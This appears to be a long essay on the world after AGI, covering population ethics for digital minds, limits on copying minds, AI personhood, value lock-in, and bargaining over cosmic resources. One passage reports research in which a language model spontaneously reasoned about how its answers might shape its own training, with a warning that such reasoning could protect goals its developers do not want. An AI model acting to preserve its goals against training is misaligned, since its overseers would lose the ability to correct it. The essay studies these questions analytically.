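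It is also unclear what counts as one voter. Shulman and Bostrom leave open whether an exact copy is a new person or the same person running twice. If two machines run the same mind through the same thoughts, it seems hard to justify giving that mind two votes. But if the copies spend ten years in different cities, they may disagree as much as twins do.

### A planner without rivals

Even a planner who controlled all resources and had no competitors or voters to worry about would have to decide how many minds should exist and how well each should live. In 1984, the philosopher Derek Parfit used the mere addition paradox to show how hard this decision is.

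Pomona College's *Ethical Theory* (2021) illustrates it with numbers. World A has 100 people whose quality of life is 1.0. World A+ has the same people and another 100 at 0.4. The extra people have lives worth living and their existence harms nobody, so A+ seems no worse than A. In world B, all 200 people live at 0.8. B is better than A+ in total (160 against 140), on average (0.8 against 0.7) and in equality. So B seems better than A, although everyone in A has a better life than anyone in B.

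The encyclopedia article *Repugnant Conclusion* (2013) explains that the same steps can be repeated until reaching world Z, where a vast number of people have lives barely worth living. If every round doubles the population and lowers quality of life by a fifth, twenty rounds lead from 100 people at 1.0 to about 105 million at 0.01. The Repugnant Conclusion is Parfit's name for the claim that such a world is better than the starting one.

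The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius has proved several theorems that state this conflict precisely. *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (Eckersley, 2019) presents the simplest, which shows that no ranking of populations can meet all of four conditions at once.

| Condition | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Quality | Some equal population with excellent lives is at least as good as any population, however large, with lives barely worth living |
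| Dominance addition | Making everyone better off and also adding people with lives worth living doesn't make things worse |
| Inequality aversion | If the badly off are numerous enough, putting everyone at one level slightly above theirs is at least as good as leaving the well off where they are |
| Egalitarian dominance | If two populations are the same size and one is perfectly equal, it is better if all its members are better off than anyone in the other |

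To see the conflict, let A be a million people with welfare 100, and suppose A satisfies the quality condition, so it is at least as good as any population whose members all have welfare 3 or less. If we raise the million to 101 and add a billion people at 1, the result is no worse than A by dominance addition. Giving everyone welfare 2 instead is at least as good by inequality aversion, provided we added enough people at 1 (if a billion is too few, we can add more). Raising everyone from 2 to 3 is better by egalitarian dominance. The resulting population, whose lives are barely worth living, is therefore better than A, which contradicts the quality condition.

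*An Impossibility Theorem in Population Axiology with Weak Ordering Assumptions* (Arrhenius 1999) derives a contradiction without dominance addition, the condition that seems easiest to drop because the newcomers create inequality. One of the conditions it uses instead is that adding people with good lives is at least as good as adding people with bad ones. The theorem requires only some judgements about who is better off, not an exact measure of welfare. Allowing such comparisons is the usual way to avoid Arrow's theorem, but here they lead to another impossibility.

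Accepting the Repugnant Conclusion doesn't help either. *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Ethics* (Arrhenius 2011) replaces the quality condition with a weaker one, which is roughly that some number of excellent lives is better than some number of horribly suffering lives plus any number of lives barely worth living. Even this weaker condition conflicts with four other plausible conditions.

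A more promising reply is to reject inequality aversion, on the grounds that an excellent life contains goods that no number of tiny gains can replace. But a planner who accepts this must leave any number of people at 1 if raising them to 2 would deprive the fortunate million of their excellent lives.

Eckersley recommends that AI systems treat some of these comparisons as undecided instead of using a complete ranking. At least two comparisons in the cycle must stay undecided, because if only one did, the others would imply an answer to it. This caution is sensible, but it leaves open what the planner should build. With enough resources, the planner could give everyone an excellent life and avoid most of the hard comparisons. But resources are limited, so creating more lives eventually makes them worse or less equal, even though nobody is competing.

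### Endowments and limits on copying

The most direct remedy is to require anyone who creates a mind to provide for it. Shulman and Bostrom mention a bond large enough to meet the new mind's needs. If running a mind costs $100 a year and savings reliably earn 2%, the bond is $5,000, and someone with $1 million can create at most 200 minds. The population then can't grow faster than the wealth set aside for it. A money bond could stop covering a mind's needs if a growing population drives up the price of energy, so a permanent share in a power station would be safer.

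Requiring people to endow each mind they create would end unlimited freedom to create minds but keep the guaranteed share and the high standard of living. The main drawback is that rich people could have many descendants and poor people none. An equal quota avoids this, but doesn't by itself ensure that anyone provides for the new mind. A society could combine the two policies and help poorer people pay for their first endowment.

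Shulman and Bostrom fairly test whether restricting reproduction is illiberal by asking whether people would accept the same rule for humans with the same abilities. If anyone could make a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine, most societies would surely limit how many people made. Such limits are also compatible with the weak version of individual freedom, which only lets people live in ways that others can share, because not everyone could copy themselves without end.

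Limits on creating minds would be hard to enforce, because someone could create minds secretly on a private computer. Bostrom and Shulman think society would have to monitor any hardware that could run a mind, partly to prevent owners from abusing the minds on it. They suggest using a digital mind as an inspector, which could search the machine, report whether it found a crime and then erase its memory of everything else. Nobody has built such an inspector. The limits would also have to apply everywhere, since a single country without them could soon outgrow all the others.

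### Votes that copying can't multiply

Shulman and Bostrom also suggest that people who copy themselves could be required to share their voting power with their copies. If Dora makes 99 copies of herself, each of the hundred has a hundredth of a vote, so she gains nothing politically by copying. This rule doesn't require deciding whether Dora and her copies are one person or a hundred.

But it is unfair to the copies once they have lives of their own. After fifty years, a copy may share nothing with Dora except her early memories, yet still have only a hundredth of a vote on laws that affect her as much as anyone. The rule also doesn't cover a mind that a company designs from scratch, because the company has no vote to share. A fairer rule might give independent minds full votes after a long waiting period, but admit only a fixed number each year. Everyone would then know how fast the electorate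 could change, and making copies faster would lengthen the queue without speeding up admission.

A society could instead design new minds to support the human minority's rights. Shulman and Bostrom find this defensible if the minds live well and endorse the arrangement, since programmers have to give them some preferences anyway. But it raises the same doubt as designing minds never to leave their community, because in both cases the designers chose what the minds would consent to.

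### Refusing status to AI

All these conflicts would disappear if AI systems had no claim to a share or a vote. Leo XIV (2026) told AI scientists on 30 October 2026 that machines are tools, not persons, and that they have no experiences and feel neither joy nor pain (*Partecipanti all'Incontro promosso dalla Pontificia Accademia per la Vita*). He said that giving them rights or legal personhood could obscure human responsibility and leave victims to face a "faceless entity" (English version quoted in Catholic Culture's *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI’s development*).

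The argument about responsibility is strong, and it doesn't depend on whether AI can feel. Suppose a company sets up an AI agent as a legal person with $1,000 of its own, and the agent causes $10 million of damage. If only the agent is liable, the victims share $1,000 and the company keeps its profits. Any law that recognises digital minds should therefore keep their makers and owners liable for the harm those minds do.

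That law could still protect a digital mind from cruelty or let it own property. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) presents a case for letting digital people own property, make contracts and sue humans, but warns that some rights could give them more legitimate power and so make a takeover easier. Society can grant some rights and withhold others, and the vote is among the riskiest to grant early.

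The Pope's claim that machines feel nothing may be true of present systems, but nobody knows whether it will be true of all future ones. Feeling also may not be the right test of whether a machine has valid claims. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026), in *Artificial Persons*, start from Rawls's view that a person, for political purposes, is anyone capable of a sense of justice and of forming and pursuing their own idea of a good life. They argue that an AI system could have both capacities without feeling anything. They don't think present systems have them, and expect future ones to have them only if developers deliberately build them that way. Such persons would have valid claims, but not necessarily the same rights as humans, because their identity and survival work so differently.

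There is a moral objection to refusing status to such a being. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) imagines Emma, an AI with a mind much like a human adult's, who is not allowed to vote, own property or sign contracts, and concludes that this plausibly wrongs her. Refusal also wouldn't remove the physical limit, because minds without rights still use energy, and their owners could still use a trillion of them to outbid everyone else for it.

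People could mistakenly deny moral status to minds that can suffer, in which case every copy adds another victim. They could also grant it to machines that feel nothing, and every copy would then take resources from someone who does feel. Both mistakes become worse as the number of minds grows, so the best course is to keep that number small until people understand far more about which systems have interests. A society that starts with a few well-provided minds can create more later, but reducing a trillion minds to a billion would require switching most of them off.

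## Keeping the future open and making good institutions last

Starting with only a few digital minds lets people decide later, when they know more, whether to create others. Economists call this benefit option value, and the same reasoning applies to most large decisions after AGI. But a society that keeps every option open can also vote away its protections against tyranny. Making those protections permanent would prevent this, but the society then couldn't correct them if they turned out to be mistaken.

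Waiting has its own risks. Suppose people must choose between two uses for the resources of other galaxies, one worth 100 and the other worth nothing, and their best guess has a 60% chance of being right. Choosing now is worth 60 on average. Assume it also ends the danger of collapse, because a civilisation spread over many galaxies is hard to destroy. Waiting until people know the answer is worth 100 if civilisation survives that long and nothing if it doesn't. If the yearly chance of collapse is 0.1%, waiting is better only if people find the answer within about 510 years, because after that the chance of survival is below 60%.

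### How long a society can last

A society with a constant 0.1% yearly chance of collapse has a half-life of about 693 years (ln 2 / 0.001). Its chance of survival halves in each such period, so it will almost certainly collapse eventually, and the same is true for any constant risk above zero. If *h*ᵢ is the risk of collapse in year *i*, the chance of surviving *n* years is (1 − *h*₁)(1 − *h*₂)…(1 − *h*ₙ). When every yearly risk is below 1, a society has some chance of lasting forever if and only if the sum of all its yearly risks is finite.

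| Yearly risk | Chance of lasting 1,000 years | 10,000 years | 1 million years | Forever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% in every century | 37% | 0.005% | Practically zero | Zero |
| 0.1% in the first century, a half of that in the second, a third in the third, and so on | 75% | 60% | 38% | Zero |
| 0.1% in the first century, then half as much in each century as in the one before | 82% | 82% | 82% | 82% |

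In the middle row, the risk keeps falling, but too slowly to leave any chance of lasting forever, because 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit. Lasting forever may not matter. Hanson points out in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* that any power ruling Earth's civilisation would have to compete with aliens in roughly a billion years. But even a 50% chance of lasting a billion years requires an average yearly risk below about one in 1.4 billion.

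Society can keep changing. Only the risk of changes nobody can undo, such as extinction or permanent tyranny, must shrink. A country could still switch between high and low taxes every decade and adopt a new religion every few centuries.

Whether that counts as lock-in depends on the definition. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman call a feature of society locked in if its long-run state was notably uncertain before some moment and much less uncertain afterwards. MacAskill, who adopts this definition in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), wants the term to cover rulers who could change course but never will. By this standard, a society that has reliably excluded tyranny has locked in one feature, while its taxes, religion and art remain open. Global value lock-in is far broader, because everyone with power holds values from a much smaller set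 than before and is very unlikely to adopt others.

In his 2022 book, MacAskill accepts that society must lock in some institutions to prevent a more thorough lock-in of values, which he calls the lock-in paradox. It is hard to decide which changes to block. A European government listing disasters to prevent in 1600 would probably have included religious freedom. A short list of only those changes that would destroy people's ability to correct mistakes is less likely to contain such an error.

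### A rule against permanent rules

Suppose a world constitution bans permanent rules. If citizens can repeal the ban, they can then adopt permanent rules, so the ban doesn't guarantee an open future. If they can't repeal it, the ban is itself a permanent rule and violates its own terms. No rule can therefore guarantee openness in the strong sense that nothing ever becomes permanent. A ban that exempts itself is consistent, but people can never correct it.

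Another apparent conflict, between openness and lasting safety, could be resolved if citizens kept the power to abolish their freedoms while the chance that they would use it shrank towards zero. A town, for example, could vote to poison its own reservoir, but it needs no eternal law against this because nobody would vote for it. If the chance that citizens will repeal the ban on tyranny instead always stays at 1% per century or higher, the ban has a half-life of at most 6,900 years.

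So lasting safety is compatible with the freedom to change one's mind, but only if a society becomes steadily less likely to make the worst mistakes. Education and experience might achieve this. Designing minds never to want repeal would also work, but the freedom to change their minds would then be worthless to them, just as the right to leave is worthless to minds designed to stay.

### Amending the rule for amendments

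Most constitutions entrench some rules by requiring more than an ordinary majority to change them. Amending the United States constitution requires the consent of three quarters of the states, so the thirteen smallest, with less than 5% of the population, could block any amendment. Entrenchment can also protect evil practices. The article that sets this threshold also barred any amendment against the slave trade before 1808.

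Unlike a permanent rule, an entrenched rule can be changed, though with difficulty. People can sometimes get around the difficulty by first repealing the clause that entrenches the rule. To prevent this, the clause can also protect itself, as in the philosopher Peter Suber's example "Neither rule R nor this sentence shall be amended," from *Entrenchment, Self-Entrenchment, and Disentrenchment of the Amendment Clause Itself*. Germany's constitution forbids amendments that would abolish human dignity or democracy, and most German lawyers hold that this clause implicitly protects itself. Yet the constitution also provides for its own replacement by one that the German people freely adopt.

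The Danish jurist Alf Ross doubted that a constitution's rule for amendments can lawfully be used to change itself. In the simplified version in Suber's *Self-Application*, the rule makes an amendment valid if and only if it meets a certain condition. For example, if the condition is a two-thirds vote and citizens use the rule to raise the threshold to three quarters, a later amendment that gets 70% is valid under the old rule but invalid under the new one. Ross argued that the new rule can't derive its authority from the old one, because a consistent premise can't imply a conclusion that contradicts it.

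His solution was an unwritten rule that ranks above the written ones and that nobody can amend. It requires people to follow whichever amendment rule is in force at the time. Suber responds, in *The Inference and Acceptance Models of Legal Change*, that legal change need not work like a logical deduction. In his view, a new rule becomes law because people accept it as law. This seems right about human constitutions, since countries have changed their amendment rules and continued to function. It also means that a supposedly eternal clause lasts only as long as people accept it.

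AGI could change that, because if machines enforce a constitution, it may no longer matter whether people accept it. The machines would also need an instruction about what to do after an amendment, for example to follow whichever amendment rule is now in force. That instruction would be Ross's invisible rule written as software, and it would be permanent unless somebody could change it.

### How AGI could make institutions last

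MacAskill, drawing on *AGI and Lock-in*, describes how a dominant power could preserve a constitution. It would train an AGI to understand the constitution and aim to enforce it, give the AGI authority over police and military robots, and store copies of it in many places. As later versions learned, the original could check that they still had the same goals, as if Americans could bring back James Madison and ask him what he had meant. Two countries could enforce a treaty the same way if each could verify what the other's machines were built to do.

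Copies protect very well against accidents. If ten sites each have a 1% chance of losing their copy in a given year, independently of the others, and engineers replace every loss, the chance of losing all ten in the same year is one in 10^20. But extra copies don't help if the developers misunderstood the AGI's goals or the constitution has a loophole, because every copy has the same flaw. Even a perfectly preserved copy could also give bad answers, because it would have to judge inventions and ways of life that nobody had imagined when the original's training ended.

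MacAskill discusses several other developments that could make values last. Each has a weakness.

| Development | How it could preserve values | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| Immortality | Rulers don't die, and can copy themselves | People often change their values during their lives |
| Designed minds | New generations endorse whatever their makers chose | Different makers choose different values, and some make mistakes |
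| Self-modification | A zealot can make his own faith unshakeable | Rivals who keep learning may outdo him |
| Technological maturity | No new invention can upset the existing order | Ideas and alliances can still change |
| A single world power | It has no outside competitors | Its own factions can compete |
| Strong defence | Whoever first holds a star system can keep it | It protects many owners with different values, who may also change their minds |

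MacAskill imagines Stalin uploading his mind and filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. He thinks such a regime could last indefinitely if nobody outside interfered. That is doubtful, because the copies would have different jobs and experiences, and Stalin did not tolerate rivals. Hanson objects more generally that immortality alone produces neither stable values nor a takeover. Firms, cities and nations don't have to die, yet their values often change, and software that could run forever becomes useless as everything around it changes.

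MacAskill's strongest reply is that rulers can secure lasting power in stages, which he calls "lock-in escape velocity". A world government that is safe for ten years can use that time to make itself safe for the next twenty, then use those twenty to secure another forty. If each attempt has a 90% chance of success, the government has about a 17% chance of succeeding seventeen times in a row, which would keep it in power for 1.3 million years. That chance is worryingly high for a regime that began with only ten safe years. But over endless time, the chance of staying in power still shrinks to zero unless the attempts also become more reliable.

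In Cold Takes' *Weak point in "most important century"*, Holden Karnofsky counts lock-in among the weakest points of his case that this may be the most important century in history. He had supported it with only a short discussion and some informal notes by Riedel. *AGI and Lock-in*, which Riedel later co-wrote, gives a much fuller account of the mechanisms, but nobody can test a claim about millions of years. Crooked Timber's *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022) objects that MacAskill treats technology as the cause of lock-in and neglects the institutions that prevent empires and sustain diversity. This is a fair criticism of a prediction that AGI will lock in one set of values, because machines that can enforce a single creed could also enforce a treaty that forbids any country to annex another.

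Limited evidence suggests that present AI models can reason about preserving goals. In *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, Højmark and Newman (2026) report on routine tests of a Chinese model for the safety laboratory Apollo Research. The model occasionally reasoned that developers might use its answers for training, so a bad action now could make similar actions more likely later. Nobody had prompted it to consider this, and the tests didn't mention training. It appeared to believe that the goals it was protecting were the ones its developers wanted.

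Højmark and Newman guess that this reasoning grew out of training in which the model learned to think about how to score well. They warn that a model could use similar reasoning to protect goals its developers don't want. In their examples, a model considers how to influence its successors, which an AI guardian of a constitution might do too. But the examples don't show that a model can preserve a goal through even one round of training, let alone for a thousand years.

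Behaviour may also carry over without any such reasoning. Forethought's *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design* argues that companies' choices about how their models should behave will have a large influence on later and more powerful models. Yet companies publish these choices in documents that they present as provisional. OpenAI writes its document for at most the next three months, and Anthropic expects important changes to its own.

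### The long reflection

If lock-in is possible, it makes sense to decide carefully before anything becomes permanent. The long reflection is a proposed period for doing so. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord places it after humanity has reduced the risk of catastrophe to a lasting low level and before irreversible steps such as redesigning human biology. Ord suggests it might take centuries or more, and MacAskill once suggested perhaps a million years.

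Hanson attacked the proposal in a 2021 Overcoming Bias post, *Long Reflection Is Crazy Bad Idea*. He argues that most irreversible change comes from many small choices that add up. For example, nobody decided that most people should live in cities, but moving them back to farms would now be enormously expensive. Preventing all such change for centuries would take far more control than preventing nuclear war, and Hanson thinks it would amount to a world government. People might also come to see endless discussion as the proper way to live. If ending the reflection required near-unanimity, a small group could then keep it going forever, which would itself be the kind of lock-in the proposal was meant to postpone.

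*The Precipice* favours as few binding international rules as possible, because Ord also fears that a world government could become totalitarian or fix bad values permanently. But his examples of steps to postpone include letting people adopt radically new biological forms, and enforcing that delay would mean controlling what people everywhere do with their own bodies. So Hanson's criticism, which is right about a pause on everything irreversible, also applies to some of the steps Ord wants to postpone.

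*The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* raises another objection, that restrictions on physical progress could weaken people's rationality and their capacity for moral progress. This is plausible, because people often learn what they value by trying new ways of living.

A narrower pause avoids most of these problems. It could forbid only a few acts, such as claiming other star systems permanently or building an AGI to enforce an unchangeable constitution, and leave cities, families and most technology alone. Hanson accepts that people might slow change in a few areas for a limited time. But even this pause would be hard to keep. MacAskill estimates that launching small probes to every star system in the Milky Way and every other reachable galaxy would take only minutes or hours of the sun's total energy output. If a thousand groups could launch secretly, and each had a one-in-a-million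 chance of doing so each year, the pause would again have a half-life of 693 years.

In *Bootstrapping to viatopia* (2025), MacAskill proposes starting with much shorter steps. The country that leads in AI could pause frontier development for a month and extend the pause if its leaders needed more time. Or it could invite every country to a one-month convention, which might adopt a constitution for one year and then renegotiate it. Short steps are easier to agree on than a pause of centuries, and people could decide on each extension with better information than they have now.

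One commenter answered that constitutions that last longer each time could gradually lead to lock-in. The danger depends on what happens if a renewal fails. Suppose the present constitution is worth 40, a better one would be worth 70, and having none would lead to chaos worth 10. If people can vote only to renew the constitution or let it expire, they will keep renewing it, even though they prefer the better one. An expiry date therefore keeps the future open only if people can also propose alternatives and vote on them before that date.

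### Protections that are hard to repeal but not permanent

A society can achieve weak versions of both safety and openness by making a few protections hard to repeal but not permanent. Suppose repealing the ban on tyranny takes a two-thirds majority in three votes, held ten years apart, and assume the outcomes are independent. If a temporary panic gives repeal a 20% chance in each vote, it has a 0.8% chance of passing all three. If people have a settled conviction that the ban is a mistake, and repeal has a 90% chance in each vote, the chance of passing all three rises to 73%.

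The delay means that people who discover a serious mistake must live with it for at least twenty years. The protection can also fail eventually. If there is a panic in every thirty-year period, the chance that one of them leads to repeal within about a thousand years is 23%. Making repeal harder would reduce this risk but leave people stuck with their mistakes for longer. The delay is acceptable for the first decades after AGI, because people will be making decisions with little experience and will need both protection and the chance to correct mistakes.

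If AGI enforces the protections, it must also accept a valid repeal, including a repeal of its own authority. People would need a way to change its instructions that no ruler could use alone. The limit on admitting new digital voters would also have to be entrenched. Otherwise, most of the voters in the third vote could be ones who did not exist at the time of the first.

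## Dividing resources so that different values each get most of what they want

Entrenched protections restrain people who would prefer something else, and a society needs fewer such protections if its members have little to fight over. The most optimistic argument about the world after AGI is that nearly everyone can have nearly everything they want, because resources will be so plentiful and people will want such different things from them.

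### Why abundance makes fighting less attractive

*Paretotopian goal alignment* (Drexler, 2024) describes "Paretotopian" futures, which nearly everyone would strongly prefer to the present and which leave almost nobody worse off. Drexler argues that the prospect of enormous growth makes such futures easier to agree on. Suppose two countries each hold 50 units of resources, and each country values its holdings logarithmically, so every doubling is worth the same to it.

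| Total resources after growth | Value of ending with half | Value of ending with 90% | Extra value from the larger share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (no growth) | 0 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| 150 | 0.41 | 0.99 | 0.59 |
| 100,000 | 6.91 | 7.50 | 0.59 |

Without growth, a country can gain only by taking from the other. If total resources grow a thousandfold, a country that receives half of them gets 92% of the value it would get from a 90% share. If fighting for the larger share carried even an 8% chance of leaving it with no more than today's 50 units, the country would do better to accept half.

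However, the extra value from seizing 90% is the same in every row. Growth makes it small compared with what a fight would put at risk, but once both countries have 50,000 units, seizing 90% is as tempting as it is today. Drexler acknowledges that his argument concerns a single decision made before the growth. He adds that most people would care more about doubling their present income than about doubling a huge windfall, which a logarithm doesn't capture. So the countries should agree on the division early, which they will do only if they believe the growth is coming. *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* also concedes that abundance does little about the desire for power over others.

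### Saturating and linear values

A saturating value is one that limited resources can nearly satisfy, such as the wish to raise healthy children in a pleasant village. A linear value, such as the wish for as many happy lives as possible, is satisfied in proportion to the resources devoted to it. About 20 billion galaxies are within humanity's reach, according to *No Easy Eutopia*, an essay by Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill. On a linear view, an ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would therefore achieve about one 20-billionth of what is possible.

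The mathematician John Nash proposed in 1950 that two bargainers should choose the deal that maximises the product of their gains, measured from what each would have if talks failed. Let *x* be the saturating side's share of all resources, and let its satisfaction be *x*/(*x* + 0.0001), so that one ten-thousandth of everything gives it half of what it wants. The linear side's satisfaction is 1 − *x*. If failure would leave both with nothing, they should maximise

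*x*(1 − *x*)/(*x* + 0.0001).

Setting the derivative to zero gives *x*² + 0.0002*x* − 0.0001 = 0, so *x* is about 0.0099. The saturating side receives about 1% of all resources, and each side gets about 99% of what it wants. The same method gives less favorable results for other combinations of values.

| Who bargains | Division of resources | Share of its wishes that each side gets |
|---|---|---|
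| One saturating, one linear | 1% and 99% | 99% and 99% |
| Two linear | 50% each | 50% each |
| One saturating, two linear | 0.7%, and 49.7% for each linear side | 98.6%, and 49.7% for each linear side |
| A hundred saturating, one linear | 0.6% for each saturating side, 38.5% for the linear one | 98.4% for each saturating side, 38.5% for the linear one |

In the last case, the saturating sides together take more than 60% of all resources, although they could be almost as happy with far less. A group can also gain by bargaining as many separate parties, just as a faction of digital minds can gain votes by copying itself. People must therefore agree on who counts as a party before bargaining.

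The result also depends on what happens if talks fail. If the alternative is a war that each side has an even chance of winning outright, the best compromise is still about 1% and 99%. But if each side would instead keep half of the resources in peace, the saturating side would already have 99.98% of what it wants, and giving up 49% of all resources would make it slightly worse off. When there is only one kind of resource, a transfer between secure owners can't benefit both. For both to gain, each must have something that the other wants more.

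### Near and distant resources

*Stratified Utopia* (Nardo, 2025) argues that different human values depend on different resources. "Mundane" values, such as family life, parties and the admiration of friends, mostly concern Earth and the near future, and beyond some point extra resources add little to them. For "exotic" values, such as maximising total wellbeing, the benefit grows in proportion to the resources used, which can include galaxies that nobody will reach for billions of years.

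Suppose all nearby resources are worth 100 to the mundane side and 1 to the exotic side, and the reverse for distant ones. If each side owns half of both, its share is worth 50.5 to it. If the mundane side then swaps its distant half for the exotic side's nearby half, each side's share is worth 100 to it, so both gain even though they started out secure.

Nardo pictures the result as shells around Earth. The innermost shell resembles the present world, but without extreme poverty or factory farming. Further out, people live for centuries, redesign their bodies or inhabit simulated worlds. The outermost shell might contain only matter arranged to satisfy some idealised value, perhaps with no conscious beings. The forecast that something like this will happen rests on four premises.

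| Premise | Nardo's probability | A reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Resources go to the values that want them most | 75% | Humanity could die out before dividing anything |
| Mundane and exotic values have comparable influence | 50% | One value system, or an AI with unwanted goals, could dominate |
| The two kinds of value still want different resources | 45% | People with mundane values may come to want galaxies too |
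| The division lasts | 30% | Contracts may be unenforceable, and attack may be cheap |

Multiplying these probabilities gives about 5%, which *Stratified Utopia* presents as a rough guess that could easily change. The calculation is valid only if each probability is conditional on the earlier premises. With these numbers, even a perfect way to make the division last would raise the total only to 17%.

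Nardo thinks markets, negotiation, war or even an autocrat with mixed values could produce this division. War is the least convincing of these, and one reader objected that the winner of a war would more likely take everything. An autocrat might satisfy both kinds of value, but the world would then have neither self-government nor divided power.

The proposal also conflicts with the right to leave. Nardo wants firewalls that stop information from the outer shells reaching the inner ones, so that ordinary life keeps its meaning. People on Earth would not know that others live far longer elsewhere. Nardo would move them outwards when they die, if they would endorse this on reflection, but people can make little use of a right to leave if they learn of the alternatives only after death. It would be better to limit contact across the borders but tell people honestly what lies beyond them, even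 if some people then found their lives less meaningful.

### Moral trade

Moorhouse and MacAskill develop the general argument in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025). They define moral trade as an exchange in which at least one side takes part to make the world better. For example, someone who hates litter could start recycling in return for a neighbour's promise to stop littering. On a larger scale, people with ordinary values could receive the Milky Way while total utilitarians receive every other galaxy.

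Groups that differ in patience or in willingness to take risks can also trade. Sometimes one project can serve two values. If one group cares only about bliss and another mainly about wisdom, they could build a society whose members are both blissful and wise. And if most people care little about digital minds but could treat them well without giving up much, a minority that cares a great deal could pay the majority to do so.

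These arguments made MacAskill more hopeful. In his 2022 book he put the expected value of the future, assuming humanity survives, at less than 1% of what it could be. He now puts it at 5% to 10%. Moorhouse and MacAskill think trade between people who disagree is a more realistic route to a very good future than waiting for everyone to reach the same moral view.

### Rivals who want the same galaxies

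Trade helps much less between people with linear values, because each wants all of the same resources. Similar values can be harder to reconcile than very different ones. For example, two people who both care about worship but believe in different gods have little to trade, whereas either could easily make a deal with an environmentalist.

The same applies to two people who both want to maximise pleasure, since they may disagree about which experiences are best. Each could then consider the other's galaxies nearly worthless. One reader of *Stratified Utopia* expected the outer shell to be divided among many such values. If ten groups with different linear values shared it equally, each group would get a tenth of what it wants.

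Wealth may also create more linear values. Once people have everything they need, they will spend further resources on whatever they still want more of. That could be happy lives for others, copies of themselves, or ever more shrines in their honour. Moorhouse and MacAskill estimate that billionaires give away about $50 billion a year, roughly 6% of what their wealth would earn at a 5% return. This is weak evidence about how people a million times richer would behave, but it gives no reason to expect the new linear values to be mostly altruistic.

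### Things that nobody can divide

Abundance can't supply positional goods, such as high status, to everyone, and people who want to outrank each other might race to claim galaxies. Nardo argues that status usually depends on the price of what people own rather than the quantity, so rivals would compete for scarce land near Earth instead. They would also have a reason to agree to stop, because both would spend a lot and might end up with the same ranking. Such an agreement is plausible between evenly matched rivals, but less so if one of them expects to win.

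Holy places are harder to divide. Nardo mentions the Temple Mount in Jerusalem, where some people would mourn if the Jewish Temple were never rebuilt and others would mourn if the al-Aqsa Mosque were destroyed to make room for it. The usual proposal is a lottery, but *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* points out that nobody has explained how to organise or enforce one. If each side values sole possession at 100 and losing at 0, an even lottery is worth 50 to each. If both valued sharing the site on alternate days at 70, sharing would be better. A lottery makes sense only when each side considers sharing almost as bad as losing.

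A value can also take few resources to satisfy and still concern the whole universe. Someone who wants no torture anywhere isn't satisfied by owning 99% of the galaxies if the owner of the rest practises torture. Moorhouse and MacAskill discuss moral views that count good and bad things separately, each up to a limit. On one such view, a civilisation spread over 10^22 stars would lose most of its possible value if one part in 10^22 were bad.

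A deal can often satisfy a meddlesome preference, meaning one about what other people do with their share. For example, most people don't want to torture anyone, so they would promise not to in return for very little. But a reader of *Stratified Utopia* described two people whose ideals horrify each other. One thinks wild nature is full of suffering, and the other thinks life in an environment managed by AI is a kind of torture. Nardo thinks such pairs are rare and that people who worry about suffering in nature would care more about distant galaxies than about Earth. The reader answered that both kinds of people already exist. If neither will tolerate the other's world at any distance, no division satisfies both, and society must overrule at least one of their preferences.

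### Threats

People who can trade can also threaten each other. In an example from Moorhouse and MacAskill, Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't. Alice can commit to mistreating many animals unless Bob gives her resources. Whether or not he agrees, he will probably think the world would be better if she had never existed.

Nash's method can reward threats. Suppose Alice and Bob both have linear values and would each get nothing if talks failed. The method then splits 100 units equally between them. Now suppose Alice arranges for failed talks to trigger something neither of them wants, which would be as bad for her as losing 10 units and as bad for Bob as losing 50. The method now gives Alice 70 units instead of 50 and leaves Bob with 30, because each is then 80 units better off than if talks failed.

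*Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)* suggests that Bob should take a fallback seriously only if Alice would choose it for its own sake if talks failed. She would lose 10 units and gain nothing by carrying out this threat, so he should ignore it and insist on half, much as Ruth could refuse to pay Milo. But Alice might already have built a machine that carries out the threat automatically, and then Bob's refusal would lead to disaster.

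Bob could also make failed threats harmless by building an AI agent that makes the same concessions to save a stack of blank paper as to save animals. Alice can then threaten the paper instead, and if talks fail, she only shreds paper. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026) examines ways to give language models such a surrogate goal. Unlike refusing all threats, this doesn't harm Alice, so she has no reason to oppose it. But she has no reason to prefer threatening the paper unless the agent yields slightly less often to threats against animals. She must also believe that the agent really has this goal. Even if everything works, Bob still loses resources to extortion.

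Threats could ruin a future in which trade otherwise worked well. Suppose people spend 1% of all resources carrying out the worst possible threats. If bad things weigh as much as good ones, the future is worth 0.99 − 0.01, or 98% of its maximum. If they weigh a hundred times as much, it is worth 0.99 − 1, or −1% of its maximum, which is slightly worse than nothing.

If people carry out threats on even a small but meaningful scale, Moorhouse and MacAskill consider a mostly great future likely only on a narrow range of moral views, where value saturates, good things can make up for bad ones, and bad things don't weigh much more than good ones. If society can prevent threats, the future still falls far short only on linear views. They therefore recommend trying hard to prevent threats, even if this requires considerable sacrifices. They haven't studied the problem deeply, and they doubt that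 law will easily solve it. Countries already punish blackmail, but their laws don't cover every threat that destroys value, perhaps because nobody can draw the line objectively.

### Starting shares and changes of mind

Trade begins from what people already have. If a conqueror holds everything, others can offer him nothing he couldn't take, and a market will preserve his advantage. Moorhouse and MacAskill list concentrated power as a major obstacle because a small ruling group may also lack anyone with the right moral view. Even when power is divided more widely, a majority can ban things that only a minority values. They give the example of psychedelic drugs, which most rich countries prohibit.

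People may also regret a deal they made freely. Suppose the saturating side accepts 1% of all resources and later adopts linear values. Its satisfaction falls from 99% to 1%, which gives it a strong reason to break the agreement. According to Nardo, this change in values could happen if long conversations with superintelligent advisers weaken people's attachment to particular places, or if someone tells an AI system to make as much money as possible and never tells it to stop.

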